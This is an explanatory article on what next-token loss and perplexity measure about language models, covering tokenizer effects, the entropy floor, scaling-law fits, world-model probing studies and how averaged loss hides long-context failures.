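# What next-token loss measures about language-model capability and where it misleads

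## Next-token loss, perplexity and the parts of a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots write by repeatedly drawing the next piece from these probabilities. Next-token loss measures how good the probabilities are. It is the model's average surprise, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is the same number on another scale. Developers train models by reducing this loss on very large collections of text, and researchers have used perplexity since the 1970s.

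Users want a capable model, meaning one that succeeds at tasks such as answering exam questions or repairing programs. Models with lower loss are usually more capable, though the reasons are still disputed. Some researchers hold that good prediction requires understanding. But the loss is a single average, which can hide many errors, and it depends only on the model's output, so two models can reach the same loss through different internal processes.

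### Scoring a model on held-out text

A language model predicts tokens, which are short strings of characters. A token is often a whole word with the space before it, and sometimes a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that the tokenizer of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens and averages 4.79 characters per token on English web pages. At each position in a text, the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1.

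Scoring a model requires held-out text, which the developers kept out of the training data, because the model could otherwise do well by having memorised it. The validation set in *Byte Language Models* (2026), for instance, has 18,523 documents from web pages, books, Reddit, Wikipedia, scientific papers and code. Scheibner and colleagues include BBC news articles with known publication dates in their material because a model cannot have been trained on articles newer than itself.

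The evaluator runs the model on a text and records the probability it assigns to the actual next token at every position. The context is always the true preceding text. If the model gave its highest probability to "dog" and the text has "cat", the evaluator records the probability of "cat" and uses "cat" as context for the next prediction, so the wrong guess doesn't affect later predictions. During generation, by contrast, the model must continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Scoring also takes little compute. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that a single pass through the model yields the predictions for all positions at once, because a mask inside the model keeps later tokens out of each prediction.

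Before computers modeled language, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a printed text to estimate how predictable English is. A language model also predicts what comes next, but it assigns a probability to every possible token instead of making a single guess.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Let the text have N tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, and let p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) be the probability that the model gives to token i after all the tokens before it. Then:

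next-token loss: L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = exp(L)

bits per byte = (N / B) × (L / ln 2)

B is the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Plain English takes about one byte per character. The loss is in nats when computed with the natural logarithm, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms. Perplexity is the same in either unit as long as the exponential has the same base as the logarithm.

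Suppose a tokenizer splits the 14-byte text "The cat sat up" into four tokens, one per word. The model gives them, in order, probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5 (invented for the example). The surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, which add up to 7 bits. That makes 1.75 bits per token, or 1.21 nats, and a perplexity of 2 to the power 1.75, which is 3.36. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.36 equally likely tokens.

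Suppose another tokenizer splits the same words into seven tokens ("The", " c", "at", " s", "at", " u", "p"), and a model using it gives the whole text the same probability as before, 1 in 128. The total loss is still 7 bits.

| | Tokens | Total bits | Bits per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-sized tokens | 4 | 7 | 1.75 | 3.36 | 0.5 |
| Smaller tokens | 7 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

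The two models predict the text equally well, yet one has a far lower perplexity. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes per-token perplexity as biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences. Bits per byte removes this bias because the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit many kinds of text, uses bits per byte wherever vocabularies must differ.

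Bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer, although many papers say it doesn't. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that give all V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. If bits per byte were independent of the tokenizer, all such models would score the same. Each token takes log₂ V bits, so bits per byte equals log₂ V times the number of tokens per byte. A larger vocabulary increases the bits per token and reduces the number of tokens, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the product is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Liu and colleagues released two tokenizers in 2025, one of which lets tokens cross word boundaries. At a vocabulary of 200,000, such untrained models differ by 0.88 bits per byte between the two tokenizers.

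The head start comes from byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build a tokenizer, which turns common strings into single tokens. Even choosing tokens uniformly at random then favours ordinary English over gibberish. A tokenizer that cuts text into fixed-length blocks of bytes gives no head start, so every untrained model scores exactly 8 bits per byte. Bits per byte therefore measures how well the tokenizer and model together encode text.

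Another correction takes the model's loss and subtracts the loss it would have if it ignored context and gave each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. Its proponents reported a correlation of 0.989 between this measure and bits per character, but Schaeffer and Koyejo found that nearly all of it came from pooling small and large models. When they removed the average for each model size, the correlation was 0.057. A smaller problem affects every version of the score. The string "cat" could be one token or three, but the evaluator counts only the sequence that the tokenizer produces. The score therefore omits any probability the model gave to other ways of splitting the string, as *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) points out, and summing over all of them is not feasible.

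### The entropy floor

Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "My sister's name is", nothing in the context may settle which name comes next. The loss therefore splits into two parts:

next-token loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

The expected loss is H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q), where P is the true distribution of the text and Q is the model's distribution. This follows from averaging both sides of −log Q = −log P + log(P/Q) over text drawn from P. The first term on the right becomes the entropy H(P), and the second becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The loss on a finite test text is an estimate of this expected loss.

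Suppose a source continues with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. Its entropy is 0.47 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit. Training can remove 0.53 bits of that loss, which is the divergence, but no model can remove the remaining 0.47 bits, which is called the entropy floor.

When two models are scored on the same text with the same tokenizer, the floor is the same for both, so any difference between their losses is a difference in divergence. Franca and Tong (2026) base their case for held-out perplexity on this in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*. The absolute loss is much harder to interpret. A loss of 2.5 nats could be 2.4 nats of floor and 0.1 of error, or 1.5 of floor and 1.0 of error, and there is no way to tell which from the loss alone.

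Nobody can compute the floor for natural text, because P is unknown. Almost every long passage occurs only once, so researchers can't estimate P by counting how often each continuation follows it. They can measure the loss of particular predictors, and each such loss is an upper bound on the entropy. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) reports historical estimates that vary widely with the predictor. Shannon's guessing game put printed English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, a gambling version of the game gave 1.25 to 1.35, data compression gave 1.46, and a string-matching method gave 1.77. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measured 2.56 nats per token with a language model. At three to four characters per token, that is roughly 1 bit per character, well within Shannon's range.

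Models that match Shannon's estimate may still be able to reach a lower loss. Shannon thought the entropy levelled off once a reader had about 100 letters of context. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models over long web documents and found that the loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters. They note that the data fit a conjecture that the entropy per character shrinks towards zero as the context grows, though far more slowly than older data suggested. For poetry, the loss did seem to level off. The lowest achievable loss therefore depends on the kind of text and the length of context, and for ordinary prose it is still unknown.

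### What must match before two perplexities can be compared

Comparing models by their loss requires the same text, because different texts have different lowest achievable losses. Scheibner and colleagues measured a clearly higher loss on poems than on Wikipedia for the same model, a difference that reflects the poems at least as much as the model. The models also need the same tokenizer. Otherwise, the comparison has to use bits per byte, with the reservations above.

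The effect of context length on perplexity is easier to overlook. A model accepts only a limited number of tokens at a time (1,024 for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019). The quickest way to score a long document is to cut it into separate blocks of that length, but then the model has to predict the first tokens of every block with almost no context. The alternative is to slide the window along in smaller steps and score only the new tokens each time. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page in the documentation of Hugging Face's widely used software library, compares the two methods using the large version of GPT-2 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. With the same model and text, separate blocks give a perplexity of 19.44, while steps of 512 tokens, which leave at least 512 tokens of context before nearly every prediction, give 16.44.

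The choice can also change the gap between two models. In *General-purpose, long-context autoregressive modeling with Perceiver AR* (2022), a model with a context of 16,384 tokens beat one with 1,024 by 0.8 points of perplexity when the window moved in steps of 1,024, but by only 0.26 when it moved in steps of 16. Much of the apparent benefit of a long context arose because the short-context model had little preceding text at the start of each block. The problem is milder when the methods being compared share a context length. *RSQ* (2025), which concerns ways of storing a model's weights at lower precision, found that the gaps between such methods stayed about the same at several context lengths, although all the perplexities fell as the context grew. It also notes that earlier papers in the field had published scores at 2,048 and at 4,096 tokens, and those should not be compared directly.

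The last item is formatting. Line breaks between articles, special markers at the start of a document and the template that wraps a chat message all change the tokens or their context. According to *TokSuite* (2025), some tokenizers collapse tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces into a single space, so a computer program loses its indentation before the model makes any prediction. A usable protocol specifies these details. Many papers report perplexity with less detail than *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026), whose protocol names the exact version of the Wikipedia test set, joins its entries with two line breaks, cuts the result into separate blocks of 4,096 tokens, discards the incomplete last block, and adds no chat template and no start or end markers.

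### Perplexity as a fluency score

Researchers also use perplexity to evaluate text written by a model, which is easy to confuse with scoring a model on human text. This measure, usually called generative perplexity, is based on how predictable one model's output is to another model. The scoring model stays fixed while the text varies, and researchers take a low value as a sign of fluent writing.

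*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) studies methods for steering a model towards a chosen topic, such as carrots, and uses a separate model, OLMo2-13B, to compute the perplexity of the outputs. Of five sample outputs in the paper, the one with the lowest (best) perplexity, 4.29, repeats "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot". Two sensible sentences on carrots as a source of vitamin A scored 5.15, and the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.31, the worst of the five. Across the experiments, perplexity had zero rank correlation with fluency, as rated by a larger language model whose judgements agreed substantially with human ones. A crude count of the different words in a text had a rank correlation of 0.81 with fluency.

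Repetition scores well because each new copy of a phrase is easy to predict from the copies before it. In the identity for the loss, the entropy term is a constant of the test when a model is scored on human text. When generated text is scored instead, that term is the entropy of the generator, so a model can improve its score by writing with less variety. Franca and Tong prove that the best possible score goes to a generator that always emits the scoring model's single most probable sequence. They also built a generator that cycles through the 64 most common tokens of a news corpus, and it reached a generative perplexity of 29.4, better than the 56.9 of real text from that corpus. Researchers often report the variety of tokens within each output as a safeguard, but this fails to catch a generator that produces the same varied text every time. *Open CDLM* (2026) shows more generally that,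 for any generator over a finite set of texts of equal length, some mixture of at most three of those texts matches it exactly on both generative perplexity and token variety.

From here on, loss and perplexity mean the score of a model on text that people wrote.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer computes an update to the vector at every position and adds it to that vector. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into the logits for the next token. Because the layers add their outputs, the final vector is a sum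 of contributions from all the parts, so it is natural to ask what each part contributes.

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector q for the current position, and a key vector k and a value vector v for that position and every earlier one. It divides each dot product q·k by the square root of the number of entries in q, then applies a softmax to turn the results into weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the value vectors. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier token, the head in effect copies information from that token's position to the current one. A layer typically has many heads, each with its own learned matrices for computing queries, keys and values.

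Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. Before each attention or feed-forward step, and again before the logits, most current models rescale the vector to a standard size, for example by dividing it by its root mean square. The effect of a contribution therefore depends on its size relative to the total, and removing a large one makes all the others larger after rescaling.

Training has two broad stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to lower the next-token loss on huge amounts of text. Hugging Face's *Glossary* calls this task causal language modeling, in which a mask hides the future tokens. Post-training is any further training after that, whether on example conversations, human preferences between answers, or rewards for correct solutions. It aims to produce useful behaviour rather than to lower the loss on ordinary text.

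Ablation means switching off a part of the model, or replacing its output with an average, to see what changes. The simplest method is to set the output to zero, but this can give later layers a vector unlike any that occurred in training. Replacing the output with its average over many texts keeps the part's typical contribution and removes only what was specific to the current text. Researchers often report the result as a rise in loss. A rise of 0.1 nats multiplies the perplexity by exp(0.1), an increase of about 10.5%, whatever the starting perplexity.

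The functional role of a part is what it computes and what the rest of the model uses it for. A head might copy a person's name from earlier in a sentence, and later layers might use its output to raise the logit of that name. A mechanism is the set of parts, with their functional roles, that together produce a behaviour. Loss measures the performance of the whole model, so ablating parts with different roles can raise it by the same amount. For example, the loss might rise by 0.1 nats after ablating either a head that copies names or one that tracks open brackets.

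## What a lower loss shows that a model has learned

Some people argue that predicting text well requires understanding it. After "Four friends split a bill of 48 dollars equally, so each of them paid", a model that can divide will put nearly all its probability on 12, while a model that only knows which words tend to occur together has to spread its probability over many prices. Similarly, the next move in a chess transcript is easier to predict for a model that keeps track of the pieces. Text contains many such places, and each adds to the loss of a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. Proponents conclude that training must produce a model of what the text is about if it lowers the loss far enough.

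Some of this argument is a theorem. The rest is a conjecture about how trained networks behave, and the evidence on it is mixed.

### Prediction as compression

The link between prediction and compression goes back to Shannon's 1948 work. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces its later history through Jorma Rissanen's idea of treating learning as a search for short descriptions of data (1978), Matthew Mahoney's use of text compression as a test of intelligence (1999), and the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia (2006).

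Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used arithmetic coding to turn language models into working compressors. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece for every possible next token, each as wide as the probability the model assigns to that token. It keeps the piece for the token that actually comes next, divides that piece in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. The final interval is as wide as the probability of the whole text, and a binary number that identifies it takes about −log₂ of that width in bits. For "The cat sat up", which has probability 1/128, that is about 7 bits, the same as the total loss. Anyone with the same model can recover the text by repeating the divisions. The size of the compressed file is therefore the total loss in bits, plus a bit or two of overhead.

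Delétang and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) that DeepMind built in 2022. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Chinchilla also did well on data unlike its training text. In the paper's results table, it compressed image patches to 48.0% and recorded speech to 21.0%, and the abstract gives still lower figures. PNG, a format made for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, made for audio, reached 30.3%. A small transformer trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% but more than doubled the size of the images. Both models compressed Wikipedia better than gzip did, but only Chinchilla had learned to pick up the regularities of unfamiliar data from the context.

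These figures leave out the size of the model. Rissanen's approach includes it, because a description is only short if the program that decodes it is short too. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so a gigabyte of text compressed with it comes to about 140 times its original size once the model is included. A low loss alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a compact explanation of the text. Scoring on held-out text rules out plain memorisation, but a model could still score well by storing a large number of partial patterns.

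In the compression view, a model whose loss is ΔL nats lower than another's saves ΔL nats per token on average. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give a formula for how much random text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better. For a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 2.65/ΔL tokens, so a gap of 0.1 nats takes about 27 tokens to detect and a gap of 0.01 nats takes about 265. They add that fewer tokens would be enough if the text came from a specialised field in which the models differ.

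### The theorem and the conjecture

The theorem follows from splitting the loss into entropy and divergence, because only the true distribution of the text reaches the entropy floor. A model that reached this floor would give the right probability to every continuation of every passage that can occur, including the sums and the chess games.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for deterministic finite automata, which are worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In a board game, for example, the states are positions and the tokens are moves. If a model allows exactly the legal next tokens after every legal sequence, it can generate every legal complete sequence and no illegal ones.

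Both results require perfect prediction, and real models fall short of it by an unknown amount. The conjecture is that models come close by learning the structure behind the text. This is plausible because a network has too few parameters to store the answer to every possible division problem, and a general rule for division would reduce the loss with fewer parameters. But the loss depends only on the output, so an enormous lookup table with the right entries would score as well as a model that divides. The loss also doesn't penalise mistakes in situations that the text never contains.

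### Estimating the distance to the floor

How near models are to the floor is hard to know, but researchers have tried to infer it from the way loss falls as models grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

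L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal model, which should match the entropy floor. A/N^α is the penalty for limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training. Both penalties are power laws, so with α at 0.34, doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by about 21%.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their results that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as the computation budget grows. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the training tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

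But the published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in one of the original charts and refitted the formula.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 |

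The original fits poorly because of two errors. The paper had rounded β to 0.28, which inflates the training penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The more serious error, which the original team confirmed, was that the fitting program stopped before it found the best values. This also made the confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The correction changes how much room for improvement a model's loss appears to leave. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 0.23 nats above E with the original constants and 0.16 nats above E with the corrected ones. That gap is nearly a third smaller, though the model is the same.

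The new constants are uncertain too. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, and looked for other constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extrapolated these fits to much larger models, the estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 on one data set and up to 146 on another. Poor optimisation caused some of this difference, but in an artificial example the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

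The formula may need changing, because it treats size and training as separate penalties. *Skaling* (2026) couples them. On one full set of runs, this cut the error in predicting larger models to about a third, though it barely helped in the farthest extrapolation. I would treat E as a constant that makes the curve fit, not as a measurement of the entropy of text.

### Which part of the loss follows the power law

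A model's loss can fall because it ranks the correct token higher, or because it assigns better probabilities while the ranking stays the same. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, separate the two. At each position they count how many tokens the model scores above the correct one, and they call this number e the rank-based error. It is 0 when the correct token comes first. They then group the positions by e. Let pₑ be the share of positions in a group and Qₑ the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens there. The loss is then −Σ pₑ ln Qₑ. Dividing each Qₑ by their sum C gives a distribution qₑ, and the loss splits exactly into three terms:

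L = −Σ pₑ ln pₑ + Σ pₑ ln(pₑ/qₑ) − ln C

The first term, which Yan and colleagues call error-entropy, measures how widely the ranks of the correct tokens are scattered. The second, self-alignment, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and its pattern of errors. Yan and colleagues call ln C "Confidence", although it depends on the probabilities of correct tokens, not on how sure the model is of its first choice.

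Suppose a model ranks the correct token first at 80% of positions, with a typical probability of 0.6, and second at the other 20%, with a typical probability of 0.3. Its loss is 0.65 nats, of which 0.50 is error-entropy, 0.04 is self-alignment and 0.11 is the last term.

Yan and colleagues measured the terms of the loss in 32 models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families, on Wikipedia, web text and code. Error-entropy fell with model size roughly as a power law, while the other terms showed no consistent trend across families. Error-entropy also made up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a shrinking share in larger ones. They conclude that only error-entropy scales with model size, and that its shrinking share explains why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a pure power law predicts.

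The first conclusion has only modest support. With all models pooled, a power law explained 86% of the variation in error-entropy on Wikipedia and 84% of the variation in loss. On web text, it fitted the loss better than error-entropy within both the Pythia and GPT-2 families. The slowdown doesn't require a new explanation, since an entropy floor would also produce a slowdown, and the fits had no constant term for a floor. Error-entropy is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. A model that always ranked the correct token tenth would have an error-entropy of zero, because the rank would never vary.

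Still, the result suggests that much of larger models' improvement comes from better telling right continuations from wrong ones, not just from better-adjusted probabilities. It doesn't show how they tell them apart, and neither does a smooth power law, which can be the sum of many small, abrupt gains.

### Evidence that models learn the structure behind the text

Models that compress better also do better on tests. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found a nearly straight-line relation between how well pretrained models compress outside collections of text and their average benchmark scores. Gundlach and colleagues later fitted an S-shaped curve to scores against loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They speculate that most capabilities improve steadily as the loss falls, though some may appear abruptly at a threshold. But they calculated each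 model's loss from its size and training data with a Chinchilla-type formula, so their curve relates scores to scale rather than to measured loss.

Such correlations make loss useful for forecasting, but they are weak evidence for the conjecture. Larger models trained on more text have lower loss and higher scores whether they learn general rules or many narrow ones. Gundlach and colleagues also limit their claim to models that imitate a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach skills that don't help predict this text.

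Looking inside the models gives more direct evidence. In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares, and a transcript lists only the squares they chose. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on such transcripts and recovered the state of the board from its internal vectors, although the training data never showed a board. Researchers usually do this with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, which they fit to predict a fact such as who holds a given square.

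*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) cites similar findings for chess, computer programs and artificial data from a known hidden process. The finding for the artificial data concerns belief states, which are the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of the process after reading the sequence so far. Two sequences can have the same next-token probabilities but different belief states, so a model that represents belief states holds more information than it needs to predict the next token.

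A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vectors, but not that the model uses it or that the representation remains accurate in unusual positions.

### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the representation holds up. They first explain why checking next tokens isn't enough, using a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if its column has room. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 disks high, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. If the players also choose columns at random, its loss is close to the floor as well.

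In another of their examples, two boards allow the same next moves, and it takes a sequence of at least four moves to distinguish them. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both boards, so a model could confuse the two for many moves before a next-token test revealed the mistake.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. They say a model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a small threshold. Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same street corner, and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board finds none of these continuations.

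They applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The pickup and dropoff points came from real rides, and the street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One training set used the shortest route between the two points, another used shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third used random walks. The models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, they usually found the shortest route, and probes seemed to recover the current location.

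The models did much worse on the new tests. The street maps that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from each model's output looked little like Manhattan. They included flyovers above other streets and streets with impossible orientations. Route planning also failed when the researchers forced the models to take detours. Models of Othello and of logic puzzles likewise did well on some tasks but failed the tests of coherence.

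Vafa and colleagues extended the work to physics in 2025. They trained a transformer on planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. When they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. A model can evidently predict the motion without learning the simple law that produces it.

One reply is that these tests go beyond what training rewarded. A model trained only on shortest routes never sees a driver leave the route and recover, so the loss doesn't penalise it for getting lost after a detour. This explains the failure, but someone who had learned the map could cope with a closed street, so the model's low loss doesn't show that it learned the map. Another reply is that the models still represent the world, though imperfectly. Rofin and colleagues confirmed that Othello models represent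 squares less well when those squares don't affect the next legal move, but found that probes could still recover them better than chance. The experiments show that excellent next-token prediction doesn't imply a coherent model of the world. They don't settle how much structure a large language model acquires from far more varied text.

### Features that only help later predictions

Rofin and colleagues explain why a model would represent a square that makes no difference to the next move. Their explanation starts with the training loss, which covers every position in a text. Later positions can read the vectors of earlier ones through attention, so training can reward information at one position because it improves a prediction much further on.

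They divide the training signal for a feature at a given position into three parts, which add up exactly to the whole:

- Direct learning strengthens the feature because it helps predict the very next token.
- Pre-caching strengthens it because later positions use it.
- Circuit sharing strengthens it because the same weights operate at every position, so a feature that is useful in one place also appears in others.

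One of Rofin and colleagues' artificial tasks shows why pre-caching matters. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed the token "A" in the first half. Recording that the previous token was "A" doesn't help a model predict the next token in the first half, but the model needs that information to predict the second half. Models trained with a "myopic" method, which blocks any training signal from a later prediction to an earlier position, never learned the task.

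Myopic training also hurt small models trained on children's stories. Their loss was 3.29 nats (a perplexity of about 27), compared with 2.53 nats (about 13) for normally trained models. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both. Models evidently learn simple syntax from predicting the next token alone, but not other things needed for good prediction.

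In Othello, Rofin and colleagues estimated how much each part of the signal had contributed to the representation of each square. The direct contribution was clearly positive for squares that affected the next legal move. They couldn't distinguish it from zero for the other squares, but pre-caching and circuit sharing still contributed to those. This explains why the model represents the board and why that representation has weak spots.

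Pre-caching is easy to mistake for planning. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues found a negative correlation between how much a feature affected later predictions and how useful it was for reading future tokens from the current vector. Future tokens seem to be readable from that vector mostly because neighbouring predictions need similar information, rather than because the model prepares for them.

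### The dispute over "just a next-token predictor"

Critics of the claim that chatbots understand often call them "just next-token predictors" or "stochastic parrots". When defenders point out that developers also train chatbots on human feedback, the critics reply that this training only adds to a machine that still basically predicts tokens.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that calling a model just a next-token predictor confuses the goal of training with the computation that results. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. The post cites Anthropic's study of how Claude predicts line breaks with a method that the training goal did not specify. Claude represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional space,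 and in effect rotates such curves to compare quantities.

The findings on pre-caching support this objection, since training rewards more than predicting the next token. The critics can point to the taxi models, which made fluent predictions despite having an impossible map. But the objection also counts against the critics' opponents. If the training goal doesn't determine what computation a model performs, then a low loss, which measures only success at that goal, cannot establish that the model understands.

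## What averaging and confidence hide

Next-token loss takes a logarithm at each token and then averages over the text, and either step can hide a failure. In the average, thousands of easy tokens can outweigh a few important ones. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes so heavily that a model can make fewer mistakes than another and still have a higher loss. Researchers disagree about which step contributes more when perplexity fails to predict what a model can do.

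### Ten tokens in ten thousand

Suppose ten tokens in a 10,000-token document answer questions raised earlier in the text. A model has a loss of 0.1 nats on each of them, so it gives the right token a probability of about 0.90. Its developers then change the model, and the loss on those ten tokens rises to 5 nats each, a probability of about 0.007. The loss on each of the other 9,990 tokens falls by 0.005 nats.

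The ten answers add 10 × 4.9 = 49 nats to the total loss, and the other tokens remove 9,990 × 0.005 = 49.95 nats. The average loss therefore falls by about 0.0001 nats, even though the model no longer predicts the answers. In general, if a share f of the tokens matters and the loss on them rises by d, an improvement of f × d/(1 − f) on the remaining tokens keeps the average unchanged.

Real tests show a similar pattern. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied LongEval, a test in which a model reads a long list of named lines and must report the number in one of them. Most of the expected answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number requires looking back through the list. The researchers computed perplexity separately for the number and for the rest of the answer, using two long-context models.

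| Model | Prompt length | Accuracy | Perplexity of the number | Perplexity of the other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 2,000 | 100% | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi-6B | 28,000 | 48% | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B | 2,000 | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| CLEX-7B | 28,000 | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

CLEX-7B lost more than two thirds of its accuracy while the perplexity of the other tokens hardly changed. Its accuracy was unusually low at 3,000 tokens, falling to 34% before recovering to 84% at 4,000. The perplexity of the number rose to 2.33 and then fell to 1.23 at the same lengths. Loss tracked accuracy well when it was measured on the number, so the logarithm was not the problem here.

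### Picking out the tokens that need distant text

Ordinary documents don't come with their answers marked, so Fang and colleagues devised a way to find tokens that depend on distant context. They have a strong model predict each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last K tokens, and compute the difference:

gain = ln p(token | full context) − ln p(token | last K tokens)

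A token counts as a key token if the distant text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable (a gain above 2) and its probability with the full context is at least 13.5% (a log probability above −2). The second condition excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full context. On LongEval, the gain alone separated answer tokens from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and the two conditions together reached 98.2%.

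LongPPL is the evaluated model's perplexity on the key tokens only. Fang and colleagues computed it for nine models on 50 US government reports of up to 32,000 tokens. They set K to 4,096 and used Qwen2-72B-Instruct to choose the key tokens. They compared the results with the models' scores on three collections of long-context tasks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so an ideal measure would have a correlation of −1 with them.

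| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Perplexity on repeated phrases | −0.44 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The row for repeated phrases tests the simpler explanation that LongPPL merely finds strings that occurred earlier in the document. The correlations in that row are much weaker.

The contrast is striking, but it rests on only nine models, and the comparison puts plain perplexity at a disadvantage. The four models with the highest plain perplexity come from the Qwen, Phi-3 and Yi families, whose tokenizers have larger vocabularies than those of the other five. Larger vocabularies tend to raise perplexity per token, so tokenizer differences may partly explain the lack of correlation.

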